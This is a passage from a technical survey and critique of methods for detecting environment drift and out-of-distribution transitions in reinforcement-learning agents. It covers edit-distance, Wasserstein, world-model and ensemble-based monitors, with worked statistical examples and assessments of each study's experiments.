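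The 5,000 or so distances per set also came from only 1,000 episodes. If all five distances from an episode were equal, the $t$ values would be too large by a factor of $\sqrt 5$, or about 2.2. Correcting for this would remove both of DTW similarity's detections at a noise level of 0.1 (p = 0.0004 and 0.048) and lower its maze score from eight to six. The inflation is probably smaller, because a factor of $\sqrt 5$ should have caused false alarms in about 38% of the 30 tests without drift, and there were none.

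Lee and Shim also draw the wrong conclusion from the lack of false alarms. They write that when their system reports no drift, one can be highly confident that there is none. A low false alarm rate is a reason to trust the alarms, but how far one can trust a report of no drift depends on how many changes the detector misses. In the maze, three of the 13 tests in which Jaro raised no alarm had drift. In CartPole, six of the 20 tests in which the Levenshtein distance raised no alarm had drift.

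### A new network at every gravity

The agent in CartPole is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Because every gravity and pole length had its own network, both the environment and the policy changed in every drift test. There are four possible combinations, and they tested two:

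| | Same environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | Tests without drift, probably | Not tested |
| Separately trained network | Not tested | All 14 drift tests |

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), a study of automatically improved learning algorithms, shows how much networks can differ after training in the same environment. It trained three DQNs on an unchanged version of CartPole, varying only the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The networks kept the pole up for 312, 355 and 324 steps on average. Turning a trace of 312 states into one of 355 takes at least 43 insertions, so traces from the first two networks would be at least 43 edits apart on average because of length alone. With an improved algorithm, two networks reached the limit of 500 steps and the third averaged 354.

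*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows that this kind of variation can produce a false positive in a t-test. In its experiment, ten agents trained on HalfCheetah with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. A t-test comparing two groups of five found a significant difference in their performance during training ($t=-9.09$, $p=0.0016$). Lee and Shim's test uses traces instead of rewards, but differences between networks could cause false positives in the same way.

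This need not always happen. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions although they differ internally. So only an experiment can show how much the retraining contributed to Lee and Shim's results.

At a gravity of 3.0, the average Levenshtein ratio between traces is 0.67 in the test without drift and 0.45 in the drift tests. At a pole length of 0.5, the averages are 0.94 without drift and 0.42 with drift. Across all the gravity drift tests, the ratio varies only between 0.447 and 0.458, so two recordings at the same gravity differ far more than recordings at different gravities.

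A different network could easily explain this gap. The high similarities suggest that the traces in each test without drift came from a single network with very regular behaviour. At a gravity of 3.0, the averages and spread of DTW similarity imply that about one pair of traces in twelve was identical after binning, while almost no pairs were identical in the drift tests. The recordings may also have differed in length. An average Levenshtein distance of 399 and a ratio of 0.67 cannot both occur with traces of at most 500 steps, so either the episodes ran past the standard limit or the two measures used different episodes.

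The tests without drift may not have used the same comparison as the drift tests. The means, standard deviations and p-values imply about 1,225 distances in each group, which is the number of pairs among 50 episodes. This suggests that Lee and Shim compared the average distance within one set of episodes with the average distance within another, whereas the drift tests compare distances across the sets with distances within them. If so, the CartPole results are weak evidence of how often the drift test raises false alarms.

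The ten measures also largely repeated each other in these tests, so they amount to little more than one test. At a pole length of 0.5, six of the ten p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.08, so several measures came close to a false alarm at once, probably because they all used the same episodes.

There is also evidence in Lee and Shim's favour. The difference in Damerau similarity between neighbouring pole lengths becomes less significant as the relative change in length gets smaller:

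| Pole length | Increase | $t$ for Damerau similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40% | −24.0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 29% | −17.0 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 22% | −16.1 |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 18% | −8.6 |
| 1.3 to 1.5 | 15% | −5.8 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 | 13% | −5.7 |
| 1.7 to 1.9 | 12% | −3.1 |

Random differences between networks would be unlikely to produce such an orderly decline, so the traces probably contain information about the length of the pole. Some of that information may come from the retraining, because a network that learns with a much longer pole may learn a different way to balance it. A frozen network could not adapt in this way, so its traces might contain less information about the change, or they might contain more because a badly adapted network could start to drop the pole.

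### The two missing controls

The more important missing control is a frozen network in a changed environment. Lee and Shim could train one network at gravity 3.0, record a baseline, raise gravity to 3.2 without retraining, and record again. The detector is meant for this situation, and any difference between the two sets of recordings beyond chance would come from the environment.

The other control uses pairs of networks trained separately at the same gravity. The drift test should raise an alarm for only about 5% of these pairs. If it raises one for most of them, it is detecting retraining, and the perfect score in CartPole would be very weak evidence that it detects drift.

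The two networks need to be trained with different seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five training runs with the same seed produced identical networks, while runs with different seeds produced different networks whose final rewards had a standard deviation of 7% of the average. Even with different seeds, two networks would not be enough, because they might happen to behave alike.

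Both controls would be more precise if the episodes had the same starting states. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) does this for CartPole and Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm must swing its free end above a target height. It trains policies with eight different seeds, then evaluates each on 100 new episodes that begin from a common set of starting states. In a drift test, matched starts would prevent an unlucky set of initial pole angles from being mistaken for a change in gravity. The permutation test would then have to swap episodes only within each matched pair, instead of shuffling them all freely.

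Lee and Shim's procedure already produces the data for better tests without drift, because it records each intermediate setting twice with the same network. For example, it records a gravity of 3.2 first as the new environment and then as the old one. Comparing the two recordings by the same method as the drift tests would give six tests without drift for gravity and six for pole length. These tests seem worth running because the average Levenshtein distance within a set changes by 4.1 between two recordings at the same gravity, compared with 7.7 between neighbouring gravities.

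### How soon an alarm would come

Lee and Shim recommend their best measures for online monitoring but did not test them online. Each maze test uses a full set of 1,000 episodes from the changed environment, so there is no detection delay to report. Lee and Shim also call the method computationally efficient but give no running times.

A rough calculation shows how many episodes the maze tests might really need. The $t$ value grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting a change if the expected $t$ is 2.8. For the Levenshtein distance at a noise level of 0.3, $t$ was about 15 with 1,000 episodes. About 35 episodes in each set would therefore have been enough:

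$$1{,}000\times\left(\frac{2.8}{15}\right)^2\approx 35.$$

At a noise level of 0.1, $t$ was about 3.6, and the same calculation gives roughly 600 episodes. Both figures assume the p-values are accurate. In the worst case of five equal distances per episode, both would be five times as large. For comparison, the theoretical limit for a moderately more slippery floor is 327 steps, or about 40 episodes, but reaching it requires knowing the new dynamics in advance.

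The experiments also don't compare edit distance with any other method. An obvious alternative for the maze is a table of counts, which needs only the same traces and the agent's known policy. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether edit distance detects anything that simple counting would miss. By contrast, *Drift Detection in Episodic Data*, which describes Greenberg and Mannor's reward-based approach, compares its test with alternatives on various changed environments and reports that the test is often orders of magnitude more powerful.

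Lee and Shim leave changes to the reward function, and changes that affect only part of the environment, for future work. There appears to be no published reply or replication.

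## Comparing distributions of behaviour

Two sets of traces can have equal average edit distances even when they have no trace in common. An alternative is to compare the whole distribution of recent behaviour with an earlier one. *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Behavior-Aware Detection and Adaptation (BADA). Lee and Shim contrast BADA with their own method, which needs no learned representation and no rewards, but did not test the two against each other.

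BADA monitors an agent that is still learning. The agent trains in epochs. In each epoch it collects traces, which here include rewards as well as states and actions, and then updates its policy. BADA looks for a change between one epoch and the next in three steps:

1. A neural network converts each trace into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in space.
2. BADA calculates the Wasserstein distance between this epoch's points and those of the previous epoch.
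3. A permutation test checks whether this distance is larger than chance would produce.

After an alarm, BADA also changes the agent's training objective so that the new policy moves away from its old behaviour more quickly.

### How far apart two sets of points are

The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving probability mass so that one distribution becomes another:

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{q}\int c(x,y)\,dq(x,y).$$

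Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two distributions, and $c(x,y)$ is the distance from point $x$ to point $y$. The plan $q$ specifies how much mass to move from each $x$ to each $y$, and the formula uses the plan with the smallest total of mass times distance.

Suppose the embedding of a maze episode is just its number of moves. Four old episodes take 7, 7, 7 and 9 moves, and four new ones take 7, 9, 9 and 11. With one number per episode, the optimal plan pairs the two lists in order of size. The differences are 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the distance is their mean, 1.5.

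Sorting does not work for longer embeddings. Liu and colleagues instead use an equivalent form of the distance,

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{f}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}[f(y)]\Big),$$

where $f$ can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. It assigns a score to every point, and the formula picks the scores that separate the two sets most. In the example, the number of moves is itself the best score, and the averages of 9 and 7.5 again give 1.5.

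BADA then applies a permutation test to this distance, $T$. If $E$ shuffles give the distances $T_1$ to $T_E$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbf 1\{T_e\ge T\}.$$

In the example, 34 of the 70 possible divisions give a distance of at least 1.5. The p-value is therefore 0.49, so four episodes per epoch are far too few to tell whether the longer episodes are due to chance.

This formula leaves out the 1 that Rizzo and Székely add to both the count and the number of shuffles, so false alarms are more common than intended. At a 5% significance level, the false-alarm rate is 5.9% with 100 shuffles and 9.5% with 20.

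Liu and colleagues stress that nobody has to set a threshold by hand. This is an advantage because a distance of 1.5 may be large in one environment and small in another. The user still has to choose the significance level, which determines how often false alarms occur.

### Four changes in a shooting game

Liu and colleagues tested BADA in ViZDoom, a first-person shooter that the agent plays from screen images. They compared it with CRL-Unsup and with a permutation test that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CRL-Unsup compares short-term with long-term rewards and needs a threshold set by hand. The table gives average F1 scores.

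| Scenario | Main change | BADA | Kullback–Leibler | CRL-Unsup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Dimmer light, new wall texture | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Health gathering | New texture on medical kits | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Deadly corridor | Fewer enemies | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Defend the line | Circular map instead of a rectangular one | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Two more competing methods did poorly in the first two scenarios. A test using weighted MMD scored 0.50 and 0.56, and the Online Parametric Dirichlet Change Point method (ODCP), which fits a distribution to the data, scored 0.55 and 0.37.

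BADA scored highest in every scenario, but its lead in the deadly corridor was small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.16 for BADA and 0.21 for CRL-Unsup).

Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to distributions that do not overlap. The divergence is infinite if one distribution produces points that the other never does, while the Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart they are. But an infinite value would not by itself weaken a permutation test, which only compares the original value with those of the shuffled sets. The problem is probably sparse data. If hardly any two embeddings coincide, the shuffled sets do not overlap either, so the divergence is about as large after shuffling as before.

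BADA scored highest on two changes in appearance. A darker room does not alter what happens when the agent moves or shoots, so it is not drift in the sense of new dynamics or rewards. Because the agent's states are screen images, darkening the room may change the embedding even if the agent behaves exactly as before. BADA scored 0.78 on the corridor and 0.86 on the new map, which both change how the environment responds to the agent.

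The scores also fell when changes were more frequent. In the basic scenario, BADA's F1 was 0.89 with two changes, 0.78 with four and 0.56 with nine. A detector that caught five of nine changes and raised four false alarms would score 0.56. CRL-Unsup, the best of the other methods with two changes, fell from 0.71 to 0.37. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent had too little time between changes to settle into a policy, so its behaviour was still erratic when the next change came.

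### An agent that keeps learning

These results provide little evidence about an observer without access to rewards. BADA's embedding includes rewards, and Liu and colleagues did not test a version without them, so it is unclear how much the states and actions contributed.

Learning can also cause false alarms in the permutation test. The test checks whether behaviour had the same distribution in two successive epochs, which is rarely true of a learning agent because its policy changes after every epoch. With enough traces per epoch, the test would raise an alarm at almost every update, whether or not the environment had changed.

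BADA's training objective reduces this problem. While there is no alarm, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal R(\tau)]-W(\mathbb P_\theta,\mathbb P_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal R(\tau)$ measures how well a trace scores, and $\mathbb P_\theta$ and $\mathbb P_{t-1}$ are the distributions of embeddings under the new policy and in the previous epoch. The second term penalises sudden changes in behaviour, so the agent itself helps to prevent false alarms. Someone monitoring another company's agent cannot count on such help.

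A frozen policy would remove the problem. The observer could leave the rewards out of the embedding and compare recent traces with a fixed set of baseline traces. The fixed baseline would also help detect slow drift, which BADA can easily miss because it replaces its comparison set every epoch. Liu and colleagues developed BADA for sudden changes and did not test it on a frozen agent.

*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) proposes another way to allow for learning. Its method, Sliced Wasserstein Online Kolmogorov–Smirnov (SWOKS), also uses rewards, together with actions and the network's internal representation of what the agent observes. To save computation, SWOKS projects the data points onto lines in many directions, sorts them along each line as in the example with four episodes, and combines the resulting distances.

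SWOKS repeatedly measures the distance between the latest block of data and an older one. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare recent distances with earlier ones. An agent that learns at a steady pace produces similar distances throughout, so it should cause few alarms. A sudden change in the environment makes the recent distances larger.

The standard test still gave too many false alarms, because SWOKS repeats it for as long as the agent runs. Dick and colleagues therefore use a significance level of 0.001 and multiply the earlier distances by 1.1, so that small increases do not trigger an alarm. They also switch off detection for the first 50,000 steps of each new task, while the agent's behaviour is changing fastest. They chose the multiplier after preliminary tests and leave its exact effect on the false alarm rate to future work.

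When SWOKS checks whether an earlier task has returned, it runs that task's policy again and compares the new data with the old. An operator, though not an outside observer, could use the same idea to look for environment drift while an agent is learning, by running an old frozen policy for a few episodes from time to time. This would separate changes in the environment from the effects of learning.

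*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists SWOKS among the detectors of environment change. Other recent methods use more than states and actions to detect drift. For example, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) monitors a learned model's errors in predicting observations and rewards.

### Network weights and visited states

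The group behind BADA also developed a detector that needs no rewards to raise an alarm. Liu (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, a doctoral thesis, describes it under the name Detection-Adaptation RL (DARL). It treats behaviour as a joint distribution of states and actions,

$$P(s,a)=P(s)\,P(a\mid s),$$

and looks for changes in both factors. DARL does not estimate the policy, $P(a\mid s)$, from recorded actions but measures how much the weights of the agent's neural network change in each update:

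$$d=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left(1+\frac{\lVert\Delta W_l\rVert}{\lVert W_l\rVert}\right).$$

Here $W_l$ stands for the weights in layer $l$ and $\Delta W_l$ for their change. If $d$ is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, DARL uses MMD to compare the states visited before and after that update. It reports a change in the environment only if the states also differ.

Liu tested DARL in four simulated tasks with two changes each. The table gives F1 scores for each of the detector's two parts and for both together.

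| Task | Weights only | States only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.36 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| LunarLander, with new wind levels | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| MiniGrid, a maze with new obstacles | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| ViZDoom, with new light and ceiling texture | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Detection from states alone worked poorly, mainly because of false alarms. In a single run with two changes, an F1 of 0.57 means the detector found both changes and raised three false alarms. Requiring both signals removed most of these false alarms. CRL-Unsup, which uses only rewards, also scored 1.00 in three of the four tasks, and 0.67 in LunarLander.

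The changes in CartPole were also very large. Gravity rose from 9.8 to 20 and the pole became 100 times heavier, whereas Lee and Shim raised gravity in steps of 0.2. DARL's perfect score on two such changes does not show that it would detect slight drift.

DARL cannot monitor a frozen agent. If the weights never change, $d$ is always 1, so the first condition for an alarm is never met. An observer who sees only traces also could not calculate $d$. The remaining method, comparing states, might do better with a frozen agent than it does in the table, since some of its false alarms probably came from the agent's own learning, but Liu did not test this.

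### Medical interns and their step counts

None of these studies used a detector to monitor a deployed agent in the field from its traces alone. The closest to field evidence is *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which analyses recorded health data, but its test requires rewards.

Their test looks for changes in the optimal Q-function, $Q(a,s)$. This is the total discounted reward one can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if all later choices are optimal. For each possible moment of change $u$, they estimate the function once from the data before $u$ and once from the data after it. One version of their test statistic is

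$$\max_u\;\sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\Big|\hat Q_{[T_0,u]}(A_{i,t},S_{i,t})-\hat Q_{[u,T]}(A_{i,t},S_{i,t})\Big|.$$

The sum covers the recorded states $S_{i,t}$ and actions $A_{i,t}$ of $N$ people, and the test period runs from $T_0$ to $T$. The square root gives less weight to times near either end of that period, where one of the two estimates uses little data. A bootstrap provides the p-value.

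The optimal Q-function depends only on the dynamics and the rewards. A new policy changes which states and actions appear in the data, but not the function, so this test can distinguish drift from retraining. The test requires varied actions, so it would not work on the records of a frozen deterministic agent without further assumptions.

In simulations where only the dynamics changed, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%, and the test detected more changes with data from 100 people than from 25. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones. In a simulation modelled on the health study, the dynamics changed at step 25, but the estimates clustered around step 30. The states took a few steps to settle into their new pattern, and a test on data from just after the change produced too many false alarms.

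The real data came from the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed newly qualified doctors in the United States for 26 weeks. Each week, an app sent activity suggestions to a random quarter of the participants. The state consisted of the participant's sleep, mood, and average step counts for that week and the week before. The reward was the week's average step count.

Li and colleagues analysed the first 22 weeks. They placed the latest change around week 16 for 141 interns in emergency medicine and around week 17 for 211 in paediatrics, and found none for 125 in family practice. They then used only the data since the latest change to learn a policy for when to send suggestions, and estimated its effect from the remaining four weeks. Compared with a policy learned from all 22 weeks, it increased steps by an estimated 129 to 168 a day in emergency medicine, depending on the discount factor,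 but reduced them by 42 to 112 in paediatrics. They suspect that conditions in paediatrics had changed twice and returned to their earlier state, so that discarding the older data did more harm than good.

We cannot tell from this study how reliable the test is, because nobody knows whether or when the interns' responses to the messages changed. The study also had no trained agent, since messages were assigned at random. Li and colleagues did not measure what the states and actions contributed without the reward, but anyone who knew that the goal was to increase step counts could have calculated the reward from the recorded states.

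### A simulated mobile network

Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, propose a monitor for agents that run telecommunications networks. They tested it only in simulation, on an agent that divides a mobile network's capacity among three kinds of service: connections that need very short delays, connections for large numbers of small devices, and fast broadband.

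The monitor calculates an index from three components:

$$D_t=\tfrac13\big(D_{\text{KPI}}+D_{\text{SA}}+I\,D_{\text{U}}\big).$$

$D_{\text{KPI}}$ measures how far performance indicators such as throughput and delay are from their normal values. $D_{\text{SA}}$ compares the recent distribution of states and actions with a reference distribution. $D_{\text{U}}$ measures the change in the agent's uncertainty, which requires a modified neural network. The switch $I$ is 1 at regular intervals and whenever another component crosses its threshold, and 0 otherwise.

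Only $D_{\text{SA}}$ would be available to an observer who has nothing but traces. If $P_t$ is the recent distribution and $P_{\text{ref}}$ the reference, then

$$D_{\text{SA}}=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P_t\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(P_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_t+P_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Comparing each distribution with their mixture $M$ keeps the result finite even if the two do not overlap.

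This component does not use information about what happens after each action, so it would miss a fault that only reversed an agent's direction around a ring. Comparing successive states would reveal that fault immediately.

The full index had a precision of 0.886, a recall of 0.926 and an F1 of 0.906. Three rival detectors, which Ameur and colleagues adapted from other uses, had F1 scores between 0.688 and 0.792. The index's accuracy, also 0.906, was about 12% higher than the best rival's and 30% higher than the worst's. These results don't match the abstract, where Ameur and colleagues claim up to 23.4% higher accuracy.

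The accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about half of the test cases had drift and that the index raised a false alarm in roughly 11% of the cases without drift. Its precision would be much lower in a network where drift is rare.

Ameur and colleagues do not report how well $D_{\text{SA}}$ alone detects drift. They plot it over time and report a correlation of 0.81 with the full index, which they take as support for the view that most drift arises from the interaction of states and actions. But $D_{\text{SA}}$ makes up a third of the index, so the two are bound to be correlated. The correlations among the three components are 0.45, 0.38 and 0.52. If all three varied equally and the switch were always on, the correlation between $D_{\text{SA}}$ and the index would be about 0.83, however well $D_{\text{SA}}$ detected drift.

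## Monitors that learn the dynamics, and shared benchmarks

A detector that compares only how often states and actions occur, like Ameur and colleagues' $D_{\text{SA}}$, leaves out what happens after each action. A model-based monitor instead learns from baseline traces to predict the next state, then checks for transitions that do not fit its predictions. Several research groups have compared such monitors with detectors that use only states.

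### Prediction error and disagreement

For the maze, the table of counts is already a predictor. A natural score for a move is the negative logarithm of its probability in the table. An intended move, with probability 0.8, scores 0.22, and a slip scores 2.30. A single slip is weak evidence of drift, because one move in five is a slip even on the old floor. But if intended moves succeed only 70% of the time, the average score per move rises from 0.64 to 0.85, and the monitor has to detect that rise.

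Continuous states call for neural networks instead of a table. The Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), which Tom Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several networks on different random samples of baseline transitions. Each network takes the present state and action and produces a normal distribution over next states, from which the monitor draws several guesses. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give the score as

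$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ is guess $k$ from network $m$. This is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest guess, so it is high only if every guess was wrong.

Taking the nearest guess allows for randomness in the environment, but it can also hide drift. Suppose a monitor for the maze drew 50 guesses from the true probabilities. A given slip would be among them 99.5% of the time, so slips would nearly always score zero, however often they occurred. Such a score detects new outcomes better than it detects changes in how often familiar ones occur.

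Another score measures how much the networks disagree:

$$z_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ is the prediction of network $m$, and $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the average of all $M$ predictions. Networks trained on similar data tend to make similar predictions in familiar situations and different ones in unfamiliar situations.

This formula does not use the actual next state. If three networks predict that a cart will be at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, their disagreement is 0.0067, whether the cart ends up at 1.1 or 3.0 metres. The score rises only if the change later takes the cart into situations that are rare in the baseline traces.

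### An early baseline and a method with guarantees

Mohamad Danesh and Alan Fern's Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network (2021) became an early baseline for this field. Later papers differ on whether it uses actions. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes it as predicting the next few states from all the states observed so far, while *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) describes its input as state-action pairs. Zollicoffer and colleagues add that it averages the gap between its sampled predictions and the actual value of each variable, then feeds these averages into CUSUM. They object that the user has to tune CUSUM's settings for each environment, which requires some idea of how large the change will be.

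In 2025, Mohit Prashant and colleagues proposed a method that estimates transitions and offers statistical guarantees. According to Aljaafari and colleagues, it trains an ensemble of generative networks to reproduce baseline transitions, scores new transitions by how badly the networks reproduce them, and sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction.

Conformal prediction compares a new score with scores from baseline transitions that the networks did not train on. If 4 of 99 baseline scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is $(4+1)/(99+1)=0.05$. Standard conformal prediction guarantees that, if nothing has changed, a p-value this low occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. The guarantee requires the new and old transitions to be interchangeable, which is not quite true of successive steps in one trace. It also limits false alarms only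 per test, not over a whole run. The chance of detecting a real change depends on how well the networks have learned the transitions.

### Surprise in a world model

Some agents already contain a model of their environment. Zollicoffer and colleagues use DreamerV2, a system that learns to predict what the agent will observe and trains the policy on these predictions. It converts the current image $x_t$ into a compact code $z_t$, and summarises earlier images and actions in a history $h_t$. Zollicoffer and colleagues treat an observation as normal as long as

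$$D\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big)\le D\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)\big)-D\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $h_0$ is an empty history.

The left side measures surprise, or how much the image changes a prediction made from the history alone. The right side measures how much the image helps when there is no history. In a familiar environment, the history already predicts most of the image, so the left side is small, perhaps 0.5, compared with $4-1=3$ on the right. Suppose lava appears in a grid world that never had any. The history no longer predicts the image, and the model also interprets the image poorly without the history. The left side might rise to 3.5 while the right side falls to $4-2.5=1.5$, and the monitor would raise an alarm.

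Zollicoffer and colleagues stress that nobody has to set a threshold. But without a threshold to adjust, the user cannot choose between fewer false alarms and a shorter detection delay, and the inequality does not correspond to any particular false alarm rate. The method also requires a well-trained model, since early in training every observation violates the inequality.

The experiments used agents with frozen policies in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. Some of the changes were not drift. For example, making the cars invisible in the game Freeway alters only what the agent observes. An outside observer would need the agent's images and actions, and would have to train a separate world model if the owner did not share the agent's model. DreamerV2 also learns by predicting rewards, so an observer who could not see the rewards would have to leave out that part of the model's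 training.

### Predicting forwards and backwards

Some transitions are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, such as the moment when a robot's foot hits the ground. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, try to allow for this with a method called ACTI. It trains one network, $q_f$, to predict the next state from the present state and action, and another, $q_r$, to work out the present state from the next state and the same action. The score takes three steps:

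$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t|s_{t+1},a_t),$$

$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)},\qquad S_t=\frac1{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19}z_{t-j}.$$

If a transition is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty cancels out in $i_t$. The second step compares $i_t$ with its average $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at the same timestep of the baseline episodes. For example, if $i_t$ at timestep 300 averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of either 3.5 or 0.5 gives $z_t=3$. The last step averages the 20 most recent $z_t$ values.

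A version without the backward network ranked changed and unchanged steps about as well and raised its alarms 2.2 steps sooner on average, so Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward network.

The backward network's predictions depend on the policy, which gives an outside observer another reason to drop it. Suppose an agent in the maze tries to move right and lands on (1,2). It may have come from (1,1) as intended, or slipped from (0,2) or (2,2). If it tries to move right equally often on all three squares, it came from (1,1) with probability 0.8. If a new policy makes it try nine times as often on (0,2) as on each of the others, that probability falls to $0.8/(0.8+0.9+0.1)=0.44$, although the floor and the forward probabilities have not changed.

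Even the forward version compares each step with the same step of earlier episodes, so a new policy that takes the agent to less predictable places could still cause a false alarm. An agent that runs for months without restarting also has no earlier episodes to compare with.

### Noise that persists

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that earlier benchmarks had neglected faults whose effects persist. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes similar errors in one image after another. To imitate such faults, they trained agents in noisy versions of CartPole, Acrobot and Reacher, a task in which a robot arm has to reach a target. At a random moment in each test episode, they replaced the independent noise with correlated noise of the form

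$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

or with noise in which each value depended on the one two steps earlier. In one series of tests they added the noise to the agent's observations. In another they added it to the state itself, which changes the dynamics.

Nasvytis and colleagues say that only the correlation of the noise changed, not its strength. Their formula would not ensure this. With $\phi=0.95$, the value in their illustration, the standard deviation of $Y_t$ grows to 3.2 times that of $\varepsilon_t$, so the noise would get stronger unless they made $\varepsilon_t$ smaller to compensate.

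They compared PEDM with their own detector, DEXTER, which does not use the agent's actions. DEXTER calculates hundreds of statistics from the last ten values of each state variable, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes them to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits data at random values until every point is isolated. Unusual points take fewer splits, so they get a higher anomaly score.

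Most results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In these tests, AUROC is the probability that a random step from after the change scores higher than a random step from before it. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over all environments and noise levels. The last two rows cover fixed changes in CartPole and Reacher, such as a heavier body or a constant outside force.

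| Change | DEXTER (states only) | PEDM (states and actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Correlated noise in the state | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Minor fixed changes | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Severe fixed changes | 0.65 | 0.93 |

PEDM did little better than guessing on correlated noise, because each step still looked normal on its own. It did very well on severe changes, which make individual steps look wrong. DEXTER, by contrast, did worse on severe changes than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that DEXTER needs a longer stretch of data, and a severe change in CartPole may topple the pole before ten new states have accumulated.

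Nasvytis and colleagues also measured detection delay, using running sums of both scores with thresholds meant to give a false alarm in 1% of unchanged episodes. DEXTER detected noisy observations in CartPole after an average of 13 to 23 steps, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM. PEDM was faster at detecting severe fixed changes in CartPole, with an average delay of 1 to 3 steps, compared with 50 to 200 for DEXTER.

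A detector with a high AUROC could still be slow to raise an alarm. When a strong outside force acted on Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but a delay of about 200 steps, so it almost never raised an alarm before the episode ended.

The real false alarm rate may also have been higher than 1%. In the published pseudocode, the running sum resets at zero during monitoring but not while the algorithm chooses the threshold, so the threshold is too low. If the scores behaved like independent noise, about 2% of unchanged episodes would cause an alarm.

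### Two statistics instead of hundreds

Aljaafari and colleagues reduced DEXTER's 794 statistics to two. The abstract describes them as an episode's mean and its similarity to a summary of the training data. In the algorithm, however, both come from the last ten values of each state variable. They are the average of these values and the similarity between the latest value $x_w$ and the earlier ones,

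$$k=s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i<w}(x_w-x_i)^2\Big).$$

For a shorter window with the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, and with $s=1.5$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, the average is 1.075 and the similarity is 1.25. If the last value were 2.0 instead, the average would rise only to 1.275, but the similarity would fall to about 0.005. The average therefore responds mainly to lasting shifts, and the similarity to sudden jumps. As in DEXTER, an isolation forest for each variable turns these features into a score, and DEEDEE averages the scores.

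Aljaafari and colleagues claim an average gain of about five percentage points over strong baselines, with far less computing. They call this accuracy, but their tables contain AUROC. The averages are as follows:

| Change | Cases | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations (CartPole, Reacher) | 12 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Correlated noise in the state (CartPole, Reacher) | 12 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
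| Fixed changes (Pusher, Reacher) | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

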